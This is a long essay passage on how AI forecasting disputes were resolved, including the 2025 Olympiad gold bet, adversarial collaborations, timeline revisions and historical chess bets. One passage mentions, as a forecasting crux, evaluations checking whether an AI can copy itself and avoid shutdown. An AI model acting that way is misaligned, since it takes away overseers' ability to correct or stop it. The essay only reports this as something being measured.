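The market's estimate of the chance of an AI gold had once reached 85%, but it was 45% on 12 July 2025, three days before the contest. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists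 graded the proofs for the company. On 21 July, Google DeepMind announced that its own language model had solved the same five problems, and the Olympiad's official graders had marked its answers. Both models scored 35 points, the minimum for gold.

The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on results from companies that had not disclosed their methods before the contest. He pointed out that extra time, hints or a choice among many answers can turn a bronze-level team into a gold-level one. His caution was reasonable, especially about OpenAI, which had arranged its own test. It mattered less for the forecast, because Christiano had already said how he would treat doubtful cases, and DeepMind's result had official grades.

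Manifold had run a market on the question since 2022, and its rules required only that either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledge a gold. Christiano, who had given the lower odds, did so, and the market paid out to those who had bet on yes. Before the result, Yudkowsky had commented on Manifold that he expected the two of them to work out how the question had settled from their own viewpoints, and that he hoped they would write it up.

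A slightly different question, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved to no. It was also about the July contest, but it required that some people outside the laboratory could use the model. If Christiano and Yudkowsky had kept the Grand Challenge's requirement of a published program, Christiano would have won his 0.13 bits, even though the same systems would have solved the same problems.

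Neither model solved problem 6, which was the hardest problem under Christiano's rule that year. His 4% forecast therefore survived all four contests.

### How hard the five problems were

In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the research group Epoch AI argued that the medals revealed little about new AI capabilities. It based this view on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team.

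| Problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 only one was hard, and Chen had given such a high difficulty rating to just two other problems since 2000. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest that spring, and DeepMind's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. So the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had already solved, and the sixth was much harder. The contest had no problem in between, where success or failure would have been informative.

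Epoch AI also read the models' proofs and found them mostly straightforward. In problem 1, a person can notice that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so every larger case reduces to a small one. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI still considered the models reliable, since each submitted one answer per problem and made no logical mistake in five long proofs.

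This argument is stronger because Epoch AI began making it before the contest, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, which distinguished results that would generate hype from results that would show something new. But the argument concerns a different question from the 2022 forecast. Someone who had followed AI closely until June 2025 learned little from the medals, because most of the surprising progress had come in the previous year or two. Christiano made his forecast before any of that progress.

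He had also expected a different kind of system to win. He wrote on Manifold before the contest that his main worry had been a more traditional theorem prover winning gold in a year with a low threshold. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and neither model did in July 2025. He put public AI progress in mathematics over the previous four years near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

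### Whether the progress was gradual or abrupt

Some people argue that the gold fitted an existing trend. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* starts from tests by the evaluation group METR, in which OpenAI's model o3 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 20 minutes. It assumes that this task length doubles every three months, and it allows for nine months of further progress, including six for the delay between building a model and releasing it. Three doublings give 160 minutes, which is more than the average of 90 minutes per problem that Olympiad contestants have.

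A critic objected that "predictable" is a suspicious word for a calculation made afterwards, and the objection is fair because the result depends on the assumed doubling time. Doubling every four months gives 95 minutes, which is barely enough, and doubling every six months gives 57. The trend is compatible with a gold in 2025 but didn't clearly predict one.

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores on that year's Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). A perfect score requires solving the hardest problem, which *Hurtling through 2026* had listed among its less demanding milestones for the year. Christiano's doubts about the hardest problems were right for the period he specified but out of date a year later.

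On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

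In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Willison (2025), asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." The proof came 16 months later. Litt had allowed that the obstacles he saw might soon be overcome, but the speed of this change would have surprised most people who in 2022 gave AI an 8% or even 16% chance of winning a gold medal.

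Both sides of the takeoff dispute can still cite this history in their favour. Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. By comparison, a silver medal in 2024, a gold in 2025, and a perfect score and a famous theorem in 2026 look gradual, which favours Christiano. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that going from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months is abrupt enough, and that his warning was mainly about what happens once AI can improve itself.

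The dispute is partly settled. An AI won gold before the deadline, and Christiano accepted the result. He and Yudkowsky could agree on what a gold medal was, but they had no comparable agreement on how fast progress must be to count as abrupt, or in which field to measure it.

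## How the people involved changed their minds

Christiano conceded his Olympiad forecast on terms he had published beforehand, but few of the other disputes ended as clearly. A small number of people gave up a claim entirely, while more gave up only the part that someone had measured and kept the rest.

### Reactions in the nine cases

The table classifies the main reactions by how much people gave up. The labels are matters of judgement.

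| Dispute | What people did | Kind of reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer networks | Minsky and Papert said readers had made too much of their book, while new researchers took over the field | Claimed a misreading; newcomers replaced the old side |
| Rules in language and thought | Pinker admitted that networks had refuted his intuitions about their abilities, but kept his view of how people use language | Narrowed the claim |
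| Learned visual features | Malik changed his mind and helped to build R-CNN | Reversed |
| Learning from a few examples | Lake and colleagues replied that most rivals had made the test easier | Kept the claim |
| Altered inputs | Three of the four Illinois sceptics made a stop sign that fooled a detector, but only with a large change | Narrowed the claim |
| Radiologists | Hinton said he had meant only image analysis, and a year later called it a bad prediction | Claimed a misreading, then reversed on the date |
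| Model size and data | Hoffmann's group confirmed a mistake in its own formula, and outsiders settled the exponent | Corrected an error |
| Larger models | Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the image bet, but not that the model had mastered compositionality | Conceded only the bet |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano accepted the gold | Conceded the forecast |

Only Malik gave up his entire position. Keeping part of a claim can be reasonable, because in several of these disputes the evidence settled only part of the question.

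Malik and the Illinois group helped produce the evidence against their own side. They may simply have been unusually open-minded, but people also find it harder to dismiss a result from a system they built, because they already know where it could have gone wrong.

Christiano made the largest change to his Olympiad forecast before there was any new progress in AI. He recalled on Manifold that he first said a gold was "significantly more than 5 years away", then raised his odds the same week after looking at old problems. He thought his final number was too low because he tended to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew and because he wanted to be consistent.

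Christiano never expected one result to decide the larger argument. "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined," he wrote in the discussion of the forecast. He had planned to raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 to only 40% after a gold medal. By November 2026, he was telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). The two probabilities concern different events, but a gold medal worth about one bit of evidence can explain very little of the difference.

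### Researchers who worked with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree on its methods before seeing the results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark asked participants in such projects about their experience. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, mostly in psychology and economics. Twenty-nine people from 13 of the projects replied, including three who had been neutral arbiters.

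The sample was only 29 people, some of whom had worked on the same project. Roughly ten (34%) reported that beliefs had changed, seven (24%) reported that they had not, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

Even the 34% probably overstates how often people gave up their own views. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so a participant could say yes when only the opponent had moved. Participants who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had come closer to them. Five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough, and nobody said the results had favoured the other side.

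All of this is self-reported, since nobody measured the participants' beliefs before and after. The sample also leaves out the worst experiences, because everyone who replied had finished a project or nearly finished one. Isch and colleagues suspect that people who doubt their own theory may avoid such projects.

Motivated reasoning could explain the lack of clear losers, but the experiments may not have proved either side entirely wrong. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely. The arbiter thought the results hadn't warranted it, because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. One participant reported that their team's results drastically contradicted an existing model partly because of a choice the team had made in its analysis. The argument over scaling exponents had a similar cause, since Kaplan's figure depended partly on which parameters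 his group had counted.

The participants found these projects harder than ordinary ones, yet 27 of the 29 would do another, nine of them only in the right circumstances. None rated the resulting research as worse than their other work. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The method seems to be better at improving experiments than at getting people to change sides.

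### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar method on a question that no experiment could answer. In April and May 2023, for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

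The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate for 2100. These questions would usually have an answer by 2030.

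The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The gap between the groups can be measured in bits, the unit used to score the Olympiad forecast. Moving someone from the sceptics' median to the concerned group's would have taken about 8.4 bits of evidence at the start and 7.7 at the end, while the gold medal provided one bit.

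Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the participants barely changed their views. They found moderate evidence against the first, that people hadn't tried or hadn't understood one another. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group may therefore have engaged less fully, but 31 hours is still far more than most people spend on an opponent's arguments.

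The second explanation, that the groups expected different things in the next few years, also accounted for little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

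Their numerical example shows why good questions had so little effect. In it, two people have different cruxes, and each thinks their own crux has a 20% chance of happening.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Before | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

If both events happen, the two people nearly agree. But each thinks the event is four times as likely not to happen as to happen, and if neither event happens, they end up disagreeing more than they did at the start. A person can be willing to learn from evidence and still expect it to confirm what they already think.

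The groups did have different long-term expectations, which was the third explanation. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. However, the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of at least one severely bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

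Rosenberg and colleagues also found support for the fourth explanation, a difference in worldview. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. Neither starting point is a forecast that someone could check in 2030. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds, so some participants were partly waiting for others to change their minds first.

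The project found that patient discussion and mutual understanding don't always lead to agreement, though its 22 participants were hand-picked and can't show how experts in general respond to argument. Malik could tell Hinton what result would convince his field. The participants in 2023 looked for such a result and found none due by 2030 that would have brought their views close together.

### When newcomers take over

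Max Planck suggested that a field can change without its leaders changing their minds. He remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, tested a version of this idea. It compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived.

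After a leading scientist died, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Economists who studied this pattern concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

This is good evidence that a prominent person can keep others out of a field, but it measures who publishes, not what anyone believes. The new papers don't necessarily contradict the dead scientist's views, and the collaborators may have left because they had lost a colleague. The findings also come from the life sciences rather than AI.

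The history of neural networks fits poorly with Planck's remark that new scientific ideas win when their opponents die. Rosenblatt's death in 1971 didn't draw many outsiders to the field, because his approach had already lost its funding. When newcomers arrived in 1986, Minsky and Papert were alive and still objecting. The newcomers had a training method that worked, and they could use it without the critics' agreement.

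### Forecasters who grade themselves

Some forecasters now publish reviews of their own mistakes, so readers can see how they change their minds before a dispute is settled. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, have the fullest record. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, which the group now defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The figures for April 2026 apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

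| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (in December) | 2050 (in July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The list mixes slightly different questions. For example, Kokotajlo's figure for late 2020 was about a "point of no return". But it shows that both men moved their dates both earlier and later, and it usually includes a reason. In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later, partly because of corrections to the project's forecasting model.

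Both brought their dates forward again in April 2026, mainly because AI programs were completing longer coding tasks sooner than they had expected. Kokotajlo made another change on weaker evidence. He had assumed that AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three years before it could replace a company's programmers, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been good judgement, but someone less impressed by the model would have no reason to make the same change.

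*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines in August, but the largest change of the year came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that roughly 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, the chance of so large an effect by then had been below 4%.

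They said the model had been wrong but couldn't establish why. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that it would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

METR was uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The economist Karthik Tadepalli had written an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed its findings, then grew uneasy about how far people were taking them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argued that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take decades think the obstacle is gathering data in other fields. METR's report didn't address that obstacle, so these sceptics could accept every number in it without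 changing their forecasts.

A different complaint is that the change came too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with its direction but thought many people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He also worried that some were now overreacting. Lifland's forecasts offer some evidence that the change came too late. Between 2021 and April 2025 he shortened his forecast five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. Someone who can predict the direction of their next change should make it now, so a long run in one direction suggests that each step was too small. But five steps are few, and real surprises could produce the same pattern.

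Other forecasters have also found that they underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed an article he had published in March 2025, which many readers accused of repeating companies' hype. He was pleased to have predicted the importance of AI agents, but concluded that he had expected too little of AI's abilities by the end of 2026. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's Olympiad result, recalled in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* that in 2021 he had forecast a score of 30% on a mathematics benchmark by July 2025 and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

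Forecasters who grade their own predictions can choose the measure that makes them look best. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, but they thought this was a worse indicator and kept the lower figure. By July 2026, with more data, they had a new preliminary estimate of 75%.

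People can also change a forecast while keeping the objection behind the old one. Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI systems' limited ability to learn made them much less useful at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still defends this claim about current systems, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### When a clarification is fair

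People who respond to an unwelcome result by saying they had meant something narrower get accused of moving the goalposts, though sometimes they did mean that. Repeating the narrower claim is a fair clarification if it was on record before the evidence came in. If it wasn't, the person may still be sincere, but others should judge the original claim as a reasonable listener would have understood it at the time.

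Marcus, a critic, deserves credit on the image bet because he objected in September 2022, nearly three years before the final result, that five requests were too few. He deserves less credit for treating the turn to methods other than scaling as vindication of his 2022 essay about deep learning hitting a wall. He had already called publicly for hybrid systems, but a reader told that the field was "perhaps already approaching" diminishing returns would not have expected several more years of large gains. Because he wrote "perhaps", he was not flatly wrong, but he would also have deserved much less credit if he had been right.

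*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the obvious test on the optimists' side, describes AI going from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In November 2025 its writers wrote in an added note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because a person can think 2027 is the most likely single year and still think the event will probably happen later.

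The clarification is fair in Kokotajlo's case, because he had written in February 2025, two months before publication, that his median was 2028. But the AI Futures Project admits that it did not report its medians very prominently, which is a fault when the year is in the title. The distinction between a most likely year and a median also does not explain the whole change, because Kokotajlo's median shifted later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

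The November 2026 update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If the explosion does happen in 2027, the writers can take only limited credit for the original scenario under the same rule, because when they published it they thought the explosion would probably come later.

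## Which features of a disagreement predicted the winner

Anyone who hears two experts disagree about AI would like to know which to believe before the evidence comes in. People who study the field's history have proposed rules of thumb for this, and the nine disputes suggest a few more. A rule is useful only if someone could have applied it at the time, so it has to pick a side without any knowledge of who won. These six are worth testing:

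1. Back learning. When one side relies on learning from data with more compute and the other on knowledge that people build in, choose learning.
2. Distrust "impossible". When someone says that machines will never do something because today's machines fail at it, expect that person to be wrong. Claims backed by a mathematical proof are exempt.
3. Extend the trend. When researchers have measured a trend, expect it to continue at the same rate.
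4. Doubt early dates. When someone gives an early date for a change in how people work, expect the change to come later.
5. Distrust untested fixes. When only the inventors of a fix have tested it, expect an opponent's test to find a serious fault.
6. Follow the experts. When one side knows more about the task in dispute, choose that side.

In the table, "right" means that the evidence favoured the side the rule picks. "Mixed" means that it favoured that side on one main claim but not on another. A dash means that the rule doesn't pick a side.

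| Dispute | Back learning | Distrust "impossible" | Extend the trend | Doubt early dates | Distrust untested fixes | Follow the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer networks | right | right | – | – | wrong | – |
| Rules in language and thought | mixed | mixed | – | – | mixed | mixed |
| Learned visual features | right | right | wrong | – | – | wrong |
| Learning from a few examples | right | right | – | – | right | – |
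| Altered inputs | mixed | mixed | – | – | right | – |
| Radiologists | wrong | – | mixed | right | mixed | right |
| Model size and data | – | – | mixed | – | mixed | – |
| Larger models | mixed | mixed | right | – | right | – |
| Mathematical Olympiad | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Right, mixed, wrong | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

None of the rules helps with the Olympiad forecast, because both men thought a gold unlikely and differed only over how unlikely.

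Many of the scores are debatable. Adversarial training, a form of learning that uses a lot of extra compute, outlasted the specially designed defences against altered images but has not eliminated the vulnerability, so "back learning" gets a "mixed". In the dispute over radiologists, the trend in image-recognition error rates favoured Hinton, while 25 years of disappointing mammogram software favoured Siegel. If every "mixed" counts as a success, "back learning" was right in six of seven disputes; if every "mixed" counts as a failure, it was right in three.

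### Learning against built-in knowledge

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, drew on 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Computers don't get much cheaper during a typical research project, so building in human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a program. Over a longer period, computing gets vastly cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that rely on human knowledge. Researchers find the lesson bitter because they like to build programs that work the way they believe their own minds do.

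Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical programs that did much more calculation.

The word "ultimately" makes Sutton's lesson hard to use. Someone who followed it in 1970 would have backed multilayer networks, then waited 16 years for a widely known way to train them and 42 years for the ImageNet result. The lesson's categories are also flexible. Sutton counts search, in which a program examines huge numbers of possible moves, as one of the two most important general methods, but Marcus counted it as symbolic, so both men could claim DeepMind's Go program.

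Computer vision is one of Sutton's own examples, so the ImageNet result can't test his rule. Only disputes decided after he published it in March 2019 can, and the rule did less well on those. Following its advice to back learning would have been right about learning from a few examples, mixed on larger models and wrong about radiologists.

Five months before Sutton's essay, Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, drew a nearly opposite lesson from much of the same history. He described a cycle of dramatic early successes, then philosophical criticism, then difficulties or stagnation, with rounds of criticism in about 1958, 1988 and 2018. Anyone extending this cycle would have expected neural networks to run into trouble just before GPT-3. Sutton's lesson turned out to be more accurate. But in early 2019 both patterns rested on a handful of cases, and neither man had tested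 his on a dispute that was still open.

### Why "impossible" has such a bad record

The rule "distrust 'impossible'" has no failures in the table, but it could hardly have had any, because all nine disputes had to be settled to be included. A claim that something will never happen can be settled only if it happens, so when a sceptic is right about such a claim, the dispute stays open. For example, Marcus's claim that scaling alone will never produce general intelligence could be true, but it could not appear in the table as a win for him.

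The rule "distrust untested fixes" can give wrong answers, so its record is more informative. It did well on defences against altered images, on the early claims that networks had matched the Omniglot program, and on Alexander's first claim to have won the image bet. But in 1986 it would have wrongly favoured Minsky and Papert, because almost nobody outside the new movement had tested backpropagation. The rule is most useful as a reason to wait for an outside test, which now often takes only weeks or months.

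### Chess forecasts and the difference between "when" and "whether"

Only the dispute about radiologists involved a forecast that practice would change by an early date, and one case can't support a rule. Computer chess concerns ability rather than practice, but it has a long record of dated forecasts. It also shows that a person can be right about timing but wrong about whether something will happen at all.

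On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk as their joint work. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes its four forecasts for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
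- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

Simon and Newell had some evidence for their forecast. With a colleague, they had written a program that found proofs in logic. Another program played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play basic chess. Simon admitted that such successful programs were "still very few", and relied on how fast the research was moving to support the forecast. On the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, one contemporary who had read about the chess program behind the forecast remembers laughing "because I knew too much about chess".

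No computer was close to winning the chess title in 1967. In the summer of 1968, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", lost a friendly game to the 23-year-old Scottish champion, David Levy, at a party in Edinburgh. According to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), McCarthy then said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet him £500 that it wouldn't. Their host, Donald Michie, took half the bet. Seymour Papert and one other person joined later, raising the total to £1,250.

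By 1973 Levy was sure he would win even if the bet ran for another ten years. He also wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. In 1978 he won the deciding match 4½–1½ against Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University. But he lost one game, the first that a computer had won against a master under tournament conditions. He wrote that the program was far stronger than he had thought possible in 1968. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* page, McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid promptly. The fourth man had not paid by February 1979.

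The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel at a 1984 conference couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player. The chess master David Levy lost 0–4 to a program called Deep Thought in 1989, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

| Claim | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be champion within ten years (1957) | Simon and Newell | A computer beat the champion after 40 years |
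| A program will beat Levy within ten years (1968) | McCarthy | It took 21 years |
| No program will beat Levy by 1988 (1973) | Levy | Right by one year |
| An electronic champion is science fiction (1973) | Levy | Wrong after 24 years |

Chess experts were right about the timing and computer experts about the eventual outcome, so deferring to experts would have helped only someone who knew which kind to trust on each question.

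Levy made two smaller bets that separate the questions even more clearly, both about an endgame in which one player has a king, a rook and a pawn and the other has a king and a rook. In 1974 he bet the programmers of the chess program CHAOS $100 that they could not make a computer play it perfectly within a year. They paid, admitting that it was so hard they hadn't started. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, who worked on the Soviet program Kaissa. Levy lost that bet about a year later and owed Arlazarov a case of Scotch.

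Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who was at the 1974 tournament, remembered Levy saying that computers would never play this endgame. Thompson did some arithmetic and decided that it was possible. The five pieces can be arranged on the board in fewer than 700 million ways, so a computer could work out the best move for every position in advance and look it up in a table during a game. Levy replied that the endgame took too many moves to calculate. That was a good objection to programs that search ahead from the current position, but it didn't apply to a table. Thompson told this story some thirty years later, and Levy's account mentions only the one-year claim, so the "never" is less certain than the bets.

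Neither side fully learned from the dispute. In 1996 Levy said he would stake his life that Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0 if he wanted to. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. In emails with Rapaport, Simon called the 1957 forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" that he would repeat for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). They were successful only if one ignores the ten-year deadline, the part anyone could check in his lifetime. Still, Simon was closer than Levy on whether a computer would become the best player.

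### Larger tests of forecasters

In the nine disputes, the rule "follow the experts" was right once, wrong once and mixed once. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, provides a larger test. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the results, including the probability each group assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

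| What happened | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups expected too little progress, but the experts did better on all four outcomes. Their lead adds up to about 6 bits, scored the same way as the Olympiad forecast. That overstates the evidence, because all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

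The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute scored all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Part of the reason is that the experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field advances quickly than when it stalls.

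In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, began holding contests that asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores. Two accounts of these contests agree that most people's forecasts were too low, but disagree about whether experts or forecasters underestimated progress more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated it the most, and that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did. The first account gives more detail about who took part.

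In the 2022 tournament, the typical participant was no more accurate than a formula that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which are easy for such formulas to predict. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not outperform the trend formula.

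Trends are less reliable when growth speeds up. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected very capable AI within 15 years. Their median forecasts for two of the five benchmarks were almost exactly right. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

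The revenue result also counts against the rule "doubt early dates", since anyone following it would have told these enthusiasts to expect less. Spending on a product doesn't always change how people work, as a hospital can buy a program without dismissing a radiologist, but so much spending is hard to explain if hardly anyone was using the product.

A newer dispute has gone against the more experienced forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that Nate Silver, a well-known election forecaster, expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. At the time, superforecasters had an average error of 0.081 on the institute's benchmark, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and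 the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the models had probably caught up.

In the 2022 tournament, accurate short-term forecasters did not agree about long-term dangers. The correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of catastrophes were all close to zero. Epoch AI similarly found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later. So far, then, a good record of predicting benchmark results gives little reason to trust someone's view of what AI will do to the world by 2100.

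### How little nine cases can show

The table covers too few disputes to estimate any rule's success rate precisely. Leaving out the mixed cases, "back learning" was right in three of four disputes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for its true success rate. Even a rule that picked the winner in seven of nine disputes, a better record than any in the table, would have an interval of about 40% to 97%.

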